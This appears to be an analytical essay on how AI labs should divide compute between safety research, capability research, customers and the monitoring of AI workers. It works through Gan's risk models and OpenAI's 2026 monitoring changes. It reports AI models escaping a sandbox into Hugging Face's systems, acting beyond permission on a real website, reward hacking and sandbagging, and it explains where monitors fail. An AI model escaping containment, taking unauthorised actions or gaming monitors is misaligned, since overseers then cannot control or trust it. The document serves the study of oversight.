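A capability researcher can train a model and test whether it solves more hard problems than before, but a safety researcher can't put a possibly dangerous model in charge of something important to see whether it causes a disaster. Safety researchers have to judge the risk from indirect evidence instead. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call many of these judgments hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that they have no clear standard for success and people make systematic errors in them. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about the next one.

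Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI workers could produce a convincing but false case that a model is safe even if none of them intends to deceive. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI workers also make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

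The last problem sharply reduces the return on adding workers. Suppose n studies address the same question, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent studies:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between studies' errors, r, is 0.2, ten studies provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred provide as much as 4.8, and no number of studies provides more than 5 would. If the lab could lower r to 0.05, a hundred studies would provide as much evidence as 17 independent ones. Nobody has measured r for AI workers in safety research, but using different models, datasets and methods could strengthen the evidence more than running another thousand copies of one agent.

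Human attention limits the return on compute for safety research too, because once reviewers are fully occupied, more AI workers only add results that nobody has checked. Labs may not have reached this limit yet. Wen and colleagues report that they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. But they chose a problem that a computer can score, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging."

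Adding AI workers therefore helps a lot on problems with a trustworthy score and much less on other problems. A lab with spare safety compute but no trustworthy scores should first have its staff develop better tests. Wen and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and expect evaluation design to replace the shortage of researchers as the main bottleneck.

### Spillover

Some safety research makes models more capable or useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case, and weak-to-strong supervision could become another. Anthropic's production trial aimed to make Claude better at judging which replies are helpful, and success would have improved the product. Work on hallucination, one of the ten failures Chen and colleagues studied, helps make research assistants more reliable. The software that lets agents run alignment experiments could, with few changes, let them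 run capability experiments too.

The share of compute a lab labels as safety research can overstate both how much safety research it adds and how much it slows capabilities. Suppose a lab labels 10 of its 100 units of R&D compute as safety research. If the product team would have funded 4 of those units anyway, the safety budget adds only 6 units of work. Suppose also that the 10 units advance capabilities as much as 2 units of capability research would. Moving the 10 units from capability research to safety then slows capabilities only as much as cutting 8 units of capability research would.

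*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) likewise favors misclassifying harmless work as capability research over the reverse. Both proposals are meant for limiting how much compute companies use for capabilities, and companies under such a limit would have an incentive to relabel capability research as something else.

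For a lab setting its own budget, the strict rule excludes too much. A method that stops a model from deceiving its users improves safety even if customers like it. A better test is whether the work would happen without the safety budget. If it would, the lab should do it but charge it to the team that wants it. Spillover also lowers the cost of safety research to the lab, as Gan allows for in his model, so a lab that ignores it may reject projects that would earn back part of their cost.

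### Spending early or late

The best argument for spending early is that a safety method can protect every model released after it is found, so finding it sooner can protect more models. Gan's model includes this effect. Bowkis and colleagues describe another reason. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI workers helps establish whether the next is safe, so an undetected error in an early generation could undermine the evidence for all later ones.

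The counterargument is that much early safety work doesn't last. Researchers may spend years on a tool that suits small models, then find that large ones need a different one. The changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggest that interpretability researchers now expect less from parts of their earlier program.

People who favor using safety compute later can argue that each chip-hour will produce more research once AI workers improve, and that some failures don't occur in weak models at all. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, though they might work on larger ones. A lab that ruled them out early could therefore have rejected a useful method.

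But a lab can't save chip-hours for later. If it postpones safety research, it uses the chips for something else, and if that is capability research, the dangerous models arrive sooner. Later models may also be harder to study. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers can learn less by reading what it writes.

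An example with invented numbers compares using compute for safety research now with waiting. A lab will release four models. The first three each carry 1 unit of risk and the last carries 7. A safety result obtained now removes a tenth of the risk from all four, or 1 unit in total. A result obtained just before the last release removes a tenth of that model's risk, or 0.7 units. If the compute that produces one result now would produce four by then, waiting removes up to 2.8 units and is clearly better. If people must check every result and this limits the gain to 1.3 times as many, waiting removes only about 0.9 units, less than the 1 unit removed by acting now. The case for waiting therefore needs AI workers whose safety results people can trust or check quickly.

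It therefore makes sense to start early on realistic tests, ways to detect cheating, and studies that need a lot of calendar time, because later AI workers will depend on them. Broad searches for better training methods can wait, since they gain the most from cheaper workers and stronger models. Safety research's share of compute should then rise as usable AI workers become available. The lab should decide in advance what would trigger the increase, because competitive pressure will be strongest then.

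### A procedure for setting the share

The lab can start with the safety projects that it turned down, shrank or delayed in the past quarter for lack of compute. It should also ask researchers what they would have proposed if they had expected approval. For each project, the lab estimates the chip-hours needed, the chance of a clear answer, and how much it would gain by acting on that answer. Even an interesting project gets a value of zero if its result would not change any decision.

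The list might look like this, with all numbers invented and value in arbitrary units:

| Project | Chip-hours | Chance of a clear answer | Value of the answer | Expected value per 1,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a promising small-model result on the newest model | 20,000 | 80% | 50 | 2.0 |
| Look for a one-in-100,000 failure | 100,000 | 50% | 300 | 1.5 |
| Have AI workers improve scores on existing safety benchmarks | 5,000 | 90% | 5 | 0.9 |
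| Train sparse autoencoders for every layer | 180,000 | 20% | 400 | 0.4 |

Next, the lab estimates the value of the work that would lose the chips. If that work is worth 1 unit per 1,000 chip-hours, the lab should give chips to only the first two projects. Suppose it has 10 million chip-hours of R&D compute in the quarter and safety research already gets 600,000, or 6 percent. The two projects raise the safety share to 7.2 percent. For a larger increase, the lab has to keep re-estimating the value of the displaced work, because it gives up its least useful work first and each further cut displaces more valuable work.

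The estimates of value are the least reliable part of this method. If the answer about the rare failure is worth 150 instead of 300, that project falls below the cutoff and the share rises to only 6.2 percent. Two people who didn't propose the project should estimate its value separately, and a large gap between their estimates is a reason to run a small preliminary study first. AI workers can help estimate costs, but Bowkis and colleagues list allocating resources between research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly, so a person needs to check any rankings the AI workers produce.

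If the list of rejected projects is empty, researchers may have given up asking for compute. Their answers to the question about unproposed work should show whether they have. If they haven't, the lab is short of people or good tests, and should spend its next dollar on those instead of on chips.

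## Taking extra safety compute from customers or from capability research

A lab that gives safety research more compute has to take it from something else. Gan compares the two large sources, customers and capability research, in a mathematical model of one lab during a period of very fast AI progress. The period starts when AI can do all coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, a regulator divides the lab's compute to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI. The regulator may take only a fixed amount of service away from customers and may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

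### How the model works

The lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

x + s + i = 1

In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The lab's stock of compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and it grows at

pace = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

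Here φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is at research. Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Gan sets it to 1/2, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

At full speed, the lab finishes in 18 months. Halving its research share delays it by only 4.1 months. At any given date and level of capability, the slower lab works at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of the full-speed pace. Its compute also keeps growing, so its research capacity, (x·K)^ε, doubles every 12 months. By month t, the full-speed lab has accumulated research capacity proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. For the slower lab to finish, 2^(t/12) − 1 has to reach 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

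In this model, a lab that waits can do the same research with a smaller share of its compute, because its total compute keeps growing. In Gan's earlier *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the full-speed path using one eighth of its compute for research instead of half. This assumes that the chips arrive on schedule even though the lab has had no better models to sell in the meantime.

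Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The speed of learning, relative to full speed, is

learning speed = ½ + ½ · √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning comes from watching the models the lab already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated safety compute, which has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it from 5 to 20 percent speeds it up by half.

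The danger at any moment is

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) · pace] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of keeping a model of that capability for a month, during which it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, since nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained model. A slower lab is exposed to the monthly danger for longer but takes the same steps. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of learning at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been. If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

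### The assumed risk judgments

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, rather than estimating the danger from data. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these figures "for the sake of example" and describes its authors as highly uncertain. In the same example, the risk falls to about 40 percent if regulators cap the risk each company may run. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduces it.

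Gan also assumes that half of the full-speed danger comes from time and half from steps, and that three quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which the full-speed lab crosses in its last three months. All the catastrophe probabilities below follow from these assumptions. Gan repeats the main calculation with a lower, 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

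### What each source costs

Gan measures customers' benefit by the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the model, so each further cut hurts them more than the last. In his main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent.

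Suppose the lab then wants to give safety research one more percentage point of its compute. If it takes that point from customers, they lose some service, but every capability still arrives on its original date.

If the lab takes the point from capability research, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models, and the lab finishes 0.11 months later. The delay reduces danger by giving safety researchers longer to learn before each level of capability arrives, but increases it by keeping the lab at each level longer. With Gan's numbers the extra learning matters more, so a point from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than a point from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, the longer exposure would matter more.

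The harm from finishing later depends on how much compute customers would get afterwards. In the model, capability research ends once the lab finishes, which frees its compute. If customers can use that compute, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so any delay postpones a large improvement for them. If the freed chips suit only training, customers stay at 45 percent and lose little by waiting.

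| Source of the next percentage point | Reduction in H | Services lost (index units) | Reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers later hold 95% | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers later hold 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are a better source of extra safety compute than capability research if they would hold more than 63.5 percent of compute after completion. The two sources are equally good at 63.5 percent, and below that, capability research should give up compute too.

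Applying the threshold requires forecasting what a company will do after it builds an AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. In Gan's model, further capability research would then achieve nothing. But a real lab might well continue it, and if the lab kept half of its compute for that research, the compute serving customers would stay below the threshold.

The threshold also rises when the regulator allows customers to lose more. Once customers have given up a lot of compute, losing each further point hurts them more, while the harm from taking a point from capability research does not grow in the same way. If the regulator allows customers to lose about 30 percent of their services, the threshold reaches 95 percent, the largest share of compute they could hold after completion. If it allows a larger loss, capability research should contribute regardless of what happens later.

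### When to use the extra compute

Holding the safety share at 14.8 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The best schedule Gan found takes the same amount from customers but uses more of it early, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The drop from 25 to 14 percent does not independently support the drop from 75 to 51 percent, because both come from the same 49 percent cut in H.

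The schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers that share in steps until it is back at 5 percent when F reaches 0.5, which happens only in month 15. A much simpler schedule does almost as well, with a risk of 52 percent. It holds the safety share at about 26 percent until F reaches 0.3, around month 12, and then returns it to 5 percent.

Early safety research protects everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, because a given share of compute contains fewer chips early on and the models running on them are weaker. This second advantage rests on the model's questionable assumption that learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not on the number of chips. A 5 percent share at month 18 contains eight times as many chips as at month 0, yet the lab learns no more from it. If learning instead grew with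 the square root of the number of chips, the growth of compute would no longer favor early safety research, though the other reasons for doing it early would remain.

In Gan's model, the prospect of better AI workers can reverse the schedule only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5 percent a month. If productivity depends on how capable the AI models are, it must more than triple over the period. The AI Futures Project may expect an increase that large. It considers time late in the period much more valuable because AI systems could then help with alignment. Nobody has measured how fast the productivity of safety research is growing.

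At the 11.5 percent budget, when the safety compute is used matters more than where it comes from. Using it early lowers the risk by almost 7 points compared with a constant share. Letting the schedule also take compute from capability research lowers the risk by less than 1 more point, even when customers can't use the freed chips. If the regulator is willing to take six times as much from customers, cuts to capability research lower the risk by another 9 to 16 points.

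### How well the threshold holds up

Gan recalculates the threshold with different assumptions. Customers can hold at most about 95 percent of compute after completion, so if the threshold is higher than that, some of the extra safety compute should always come from capability research.

| Change to the model | Threshold (63.5% in the main case) |
|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed between 5% and 90% | 63.5% |
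| Different sources and timing of danger, or a different effect of the pause | 61.8% to 65.3% |
| Full-speed period of 9 or 36 months | 60.6% or 60.9% |
| Danger continues after completion | At most 66.2% |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Three quarters or nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 75.2% or 116% |
| Capability research has 35% or 65% of compute at full speed | 46.6% or 97.4% |
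| ε of 1 or 0.3 | 41.1% or 98.2% |
| Customers' benefit grows with the 0.75 or 0.25 power of services | 42.9% or 239.9% |

The threshold hardly depends on the risk judgments, which are the most speculative inputs. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent can use the same threshold as someone who thinks it is 75 percent. The threshold depends far more on facts a lab could measure, such as how much of its compute goes to capability research and how much that research would slow if it had less.

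Researchers could also measure how much customers value additional compute. Gan's main case assumes a square-root benefit, which implies that customers' use of AI rises by about 2 percent when its price falls by 1 percent. The estimates he cites don't favor that case, because they put the rise at just above 1 percent. Taken literally, they would push the threshold far above 100 percent, so capability research should always contribute to the extra safety compute. But the estimates describe short-run behavior, and customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to find new uses.

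Danger that continues after completion barely changes where the extra safety compute should come from, but it makes catastrophe much more likely. If a finished system stays as dangerous per month as it was at completion, except as further safety research reduces the danger, a constant rule that takes about 10 points from customers still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The fall in that chance from 75 to 51 percent therefore holds only if the danger ends when the lab finishes the system.

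Gan also assumes that the regulator can see what each chip is doing and can enforce the split. He does consider that safety research may also advance capabilities, and he examines how much the regulator loses by committing to a constant split before knowing how safety research works. Without such spillover, the loss is at most 0.15 points of risk at the 11.5 percent budget. If a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, the loss can reach 5.9 points, because a regulator who knew about the spillover could have assigned more compute to safety research. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding out how much spillover there is than from waiting to learn how productive safety research will be. The model does not cover the separate problem of labs labeling capability research as safety research.

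### What one lab's accounts imply

If capability research uses more than 64 percent of a lab's compute, the threshold is above the share customers could hold after completion, so the extra safety compute should come from capability research in every case. If capability research uses less than 42 percent, the extra compute should come from customers, even if they could never use the freed chips. A percentage point of the lab's compute is a smaller fraction of a larger research program, so taking it causes less delay.

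Gan applies this to Anthropic and concludes from his 73 percent figure for 2026 that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the threshold where the answer changes. For OpenAI, he cites an estimate of about half in 2025, so the answer depends on how much compute customers could use later.

The conclusion about Anthropic is less certain than it seems, because the 73 percent includes more than capability research. If safety research used about 4 percent of all compute, and free users and employees outside research used another 5 percent, capability research would use 64 percent, the threshold at which the conclusion reverses. Gan acknowledges that capability research's true share could be even lower.

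Gan also infers that Anthropic, because it is short of compute and puts research first, already sells customers less than they would buy, so cutting their share further would be expensive. But in his model, the benefit customers get from more compute depends on how quickly that benefit diminishes, and a shortage alone doesn't show this.

### Competing labs

This model represents rivals only through its 12-month limit on delay. The limit stands for a competitor that is about a year behind and never reacts.

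*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The model leaves out customers, so resources for extra safety have to come from speed. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out.

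Gan (2026) adds competition to his own model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while the safety share stays at 5 percent and customers get the rest. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The three labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. If they had to follow a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, take 69 months, and face a 6 percent risk.

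The 18 months is an input to the model, because Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put exactly half of their compute into capability research. The 69 months is an extreme case that no government or company has proposed. If the common rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, capability research falls to 7.7 percent of compute and the risk falls to 47 percent. That is only slightly better than the 51 percent in the single-lab model, where the compute for early safety research comes from customers and nothing is delayed.

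But competing labs might not keep their research share constant when safety research gets more compute. In this model, if a regulator raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 10 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent because development has become less dangerous. With a 25 percent safety share, they raise research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on research. Real labs would surely keep far more compute for customers, since the model leaves out revenue during the race. Still, a rule that takes safety compute from customers should also limit capability research, or labs may take compute from customers for that too.

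The models differ on what one lab can achieve alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a credible commitment by one firm to move more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts capability research almost to zero, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve. If the lab makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down when the prize is large relative to what each lab would have anyway, and speed up when it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two.

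Other work also finds that rivals can respond in either direction. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), show that firms may release AI too early because they want a first-mover advantage, or may wait to learn from a rival's experience. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms whose danger depends on how far AI capability is ahead of safety. When the firms are level, both pause if that gap is small and race if it is large. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach early.

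*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from people as well. In each round, participants chose between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on their opponent's behavior and on a fear of falling behind. A lab that slows down lets its rivals get ahead, so this evidence suggests the concern may be that the lab itself will make unsafe choices later.

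A lab acting alone has a competitive reason to take safety compute from customers rather than capability research, because it can then release its AI models on time and avoid falling behind. But it would lose revenue, which neither of Gan's models includes. A lab that cut its customers' share of compute by a quarter might soon be unable to pay for the compute growth assumed in both models.

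## Budgeting compute to monitor AI workers

A lab can give safety research a fixed share of its compute, but monitoring is harder to budget this way because every AI worker the lab adds produces more actions to check. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorized actions or pursues a strategy nobody approved. Labs have other models review most of what the workers write and do, and people review only a small part, so monitoring uses compute mainly for inference.

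The amount of text to monitor is growing fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their usage is growing faster than that of other teams. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. A single instruction from a researcher can therefore produce dozens of transcripts, the records of what each agent read, wrote and did.

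### Checks before an action and reviews afterwards

A monitor can check an action before the worker carries it out, or review it later. Checking first can prevent harm, but the worker has to wait. Suppose a worker takes 1,000 actions a day and an automatic check takes two seconds. The checks add 33 minutes. If one action in 100 also needs a person's approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, the worker waits another 100 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

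People also review actions less carefully when they have to approve many. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention. The 93 percent doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are presumably harmless. Still, Anthropic built a mode in which classifiers make many of these decisions instead of users.

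Reviewing transcripts afterwards doesn't delay the work. The lab can do it when chips are idle, or repeat it later with a better monitor. Reviews can also cover a lot of text. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests during which its models had reached the open internet. At an average of 2,000 tokens per transcript, that would be about 960 billion tokens. Reading them would cost about $96,000 at a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million tokens, and $2.9 million at $3.

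But reviewing an action afterward can't undo it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A check beforehand might have prevented this. It therefore makes sense to check irreversible actions before they happen and review the rest later. Blockchain News reported in March 2026 that OpenAI similarly wanted to evaluate high-risk actions before execution instead of flagging them afterward.

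### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On August 18, it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

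OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, as well as all inference in which Astra uses tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage.

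OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first flags a concern, so staff review its actions quickly after they happen rather than checking them beforehand.

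OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, but said the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* mentions "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring," which could be misread as a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Within a monitored training run, the 20 percent applies only to inference, so if inference takes 70 percent of the run's compute (an invented figure), monitoring adds 14 percent to the run.

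OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a large amount of computing power, "not just to alignment research, but also to these new monitoring systems." As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Altman didn't say how much compute was moved or which work lost it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost of the August changes reflects internal research and that the company won't pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web. In September, OpenAI added monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost." The spokesperson's earlier assurance may not apply to this monitoring. A lab that monitors its customers' agents as well as its own AI workers has to budget for much more compute.

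### Working out the budget

The cost as a share of the whole lab is

monitoring's share of all compute = monitored work's share of all compute × monitoring overhead

If monitored work takes 30 percent of a lab's compute and the overhead is 20 percent, monitoring takes 6 percent of the lab's compute. That is more than the roughly 4 percent of its total compute that Anthropic appears to have used for safety research in July. A lab could therefore use much more compute for safety without doing any more safety research.

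Monitoring takes 6 percent of the lab's compute if the lab keeps its AI workers at 30 percent and takes the monitoring compute from something else. If monitoring has to come out of the workers' 30 percent, 25 points go to work and 5 to monitoring. The lab then gets 17 percent less work, which gives the team running the workers a good reason to look for monitors that use less compute. If the monitoring compute comes from another budget, the team has no such reason and may launch workers whose output isn't worth the compute needed to check it.

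The overhead depends on the monitor's size and how much it reads. By the earlier rule of two operations per weight for each token, a monitor adds about 20 percent in operations if it has a fifth as many weights as the worker and reads everything once, or if it is as large as the worker and reads only a fifth. The percentage increase in chip-hours is usually smaller, because a model can read existing text faster than it can write new text.

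### The fraction that people read

When a lab doubles its workers' compute, it can also double the compute for monitoring if it has the chips, but its staff can't read more transcripts unless it hires more people. The table uses invented numbers. The lab has 100 units of total compute today, the monitor flags 1 percent of transcripts, and staff can read 100 transcripts a week.

| Workers' compute | Monitoring compute | Transcripts a week | Flagged | Read by people | Share of flagged transcripts read |
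|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 60 | 12 | 2 million | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 120 | 24 | 4 million | 40,000 | 100 | 0.25% |

To keep reading 1 percent of flagged transcripts, the lab would need twice as many staff for the second row and four times as many for the third. The fraction read can also fall when compute stays constant. If better models let each chip do four times as much work, the same chips may produce four times as many transcripts for people to review.

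"Read by people" also overstates how much people read. Some agents' transcripts run to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, people read a summary that another model wrote, or the passages it selected.

Investigating even one incident can take a lot of compute. In the Hugging Face incident, agents left about 1,300 transcripts and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). METR's small team, which investigated the incident, delegated much of the reading to AI agents and spent about $400,000 on them, or about $300 per transcript if the message board is ignored. It had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR warned that the agents it used were often unreliable and may have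 made errors it did not catch.

Reading a shrinking fraction of transcripts matters less if the lab only wants to know how common misbehavior is. If staff read 100 transcripts chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent contain a problem. This holds whether the workers produced one million transcripts or four million. But 3 percent of four million is 120,000 transcripts, and a sample of 100 would miss almost all of them. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, staff would have to read about 30,000 transcripts without finding a problem.

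Anthropic included the oversight of agents among its September measurements. It plans to give outside evaluators embedded in the company access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The share of flagged transcripts that people read would be useful to track, but only together with how the lab chose the transcripts and how much of each one people read.

### Cheap monitors, strong monitors and samples

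A lab that doesn't have enough compute for a strong monitor to read everything can use a weaker monitor that uses less compute on everything, use the strong one on a sample, or combine the two. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious misbehavior. The weaker monitor adds a compute overhead of 15 percent, catches half of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The strong monitor would add 100 percent if it read everything. It catches 90 percent of the bad transcripts it reads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. People can read 300 flagged transcripts, which they pick at random, and they always recognize misbehavior.

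| Arrangement | Overhead | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Bad transcripts that people confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor on everything | 15% | 50 | 4,995 | 3 |
| Strong monitor on a random fifth | 20% | 18 | 200 | 18 |
| Cheap monitor on everything, strong monitor on what it flags | 20% | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The low-compute monitor flags far more misbehavior than the strong monitor, which reads only a sample of transcripts, but it raises so many false alarms that people find little of that misbehavior. Combining the monitors works best because the strong one uses its compute on the most suspicious transcripts. But if the strong monitor tends to repeat the low-compute monitor's false alarms, people will again have too much to read.

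OpenAI uses a combination of this kind. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (the small detectors), a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The compute such a system needs depends heavily on how often each stage passes something on. In an invented example, probes add 1 percent, a reviewer that would add 50 percent if it read everything reads a fifth of the activity, and an investigator that would add 300 percent reads 3 percent of it. The overhead is then 1 + 10 + 9 = 20 percent. If the investigator has to read twice as much, the overhead rises to 29 percent, so reducing false alarms in the early stages can save a lot of compute.

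### Whether more compute makes a better monitor

Published tests of monitors mostly compare models, not amounts of compute. Hall and Thompson tested monitors ranging from GPT-5 nano, a small model, to GPT-6 Astra on transcripts that METR had collected and people had labeled for misbehavior. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80 percent of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers had instructed the models to sabotage their tasks.

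A newer or larger model may not help much on the easier cases. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' summary of the study, reports that GPT-5, which is more than a year older than Astra, caught 98 percent of the cheating. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a lab should expect roughly that ratio if 3 to 4 percent of transcripts contain misbehavior. If only one in 1,000 does, a monitor with the same rates produces about 51 false alarms for each real catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but don't look feasible where a lab has to catch nearly every case.

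A monitor that uses little compute sometimes catches things that a more compute-intensive one misses. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes activation probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward. The probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire calls using a second language model as a judge slow and prohibitively expensive, though it sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this comparison. Still, a lab should compare each monitor's catch rate at the false-alarm rate its staff can handle, rather than assume that the monitor using the most compute is best.

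The compute needed to monitor at a given quality can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that keeps its monitoring overhead at 20 percent through such a change may get less oversight.

### Fewer workers or slower work

The lab can also reduce the amount of activity it has to monitor by running fewer workers. In the earlier formula for dividing compute between workers and experiments, a 20 percent monitoring overhead has the same effect as making workers 17 percent less productive. If the best split without monitoring was half and half, the best share for workers and their monitors together becomes 52 percent when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 45 percent when it is 2. Monitoring alone is therefore little reason to change the split.

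Limiting what AI workers can access also reduces the need for checks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing therefore saves monitoring compute but uses engineers' time, which may be a bad trade for a lab that is shorter of engineers than of chips.

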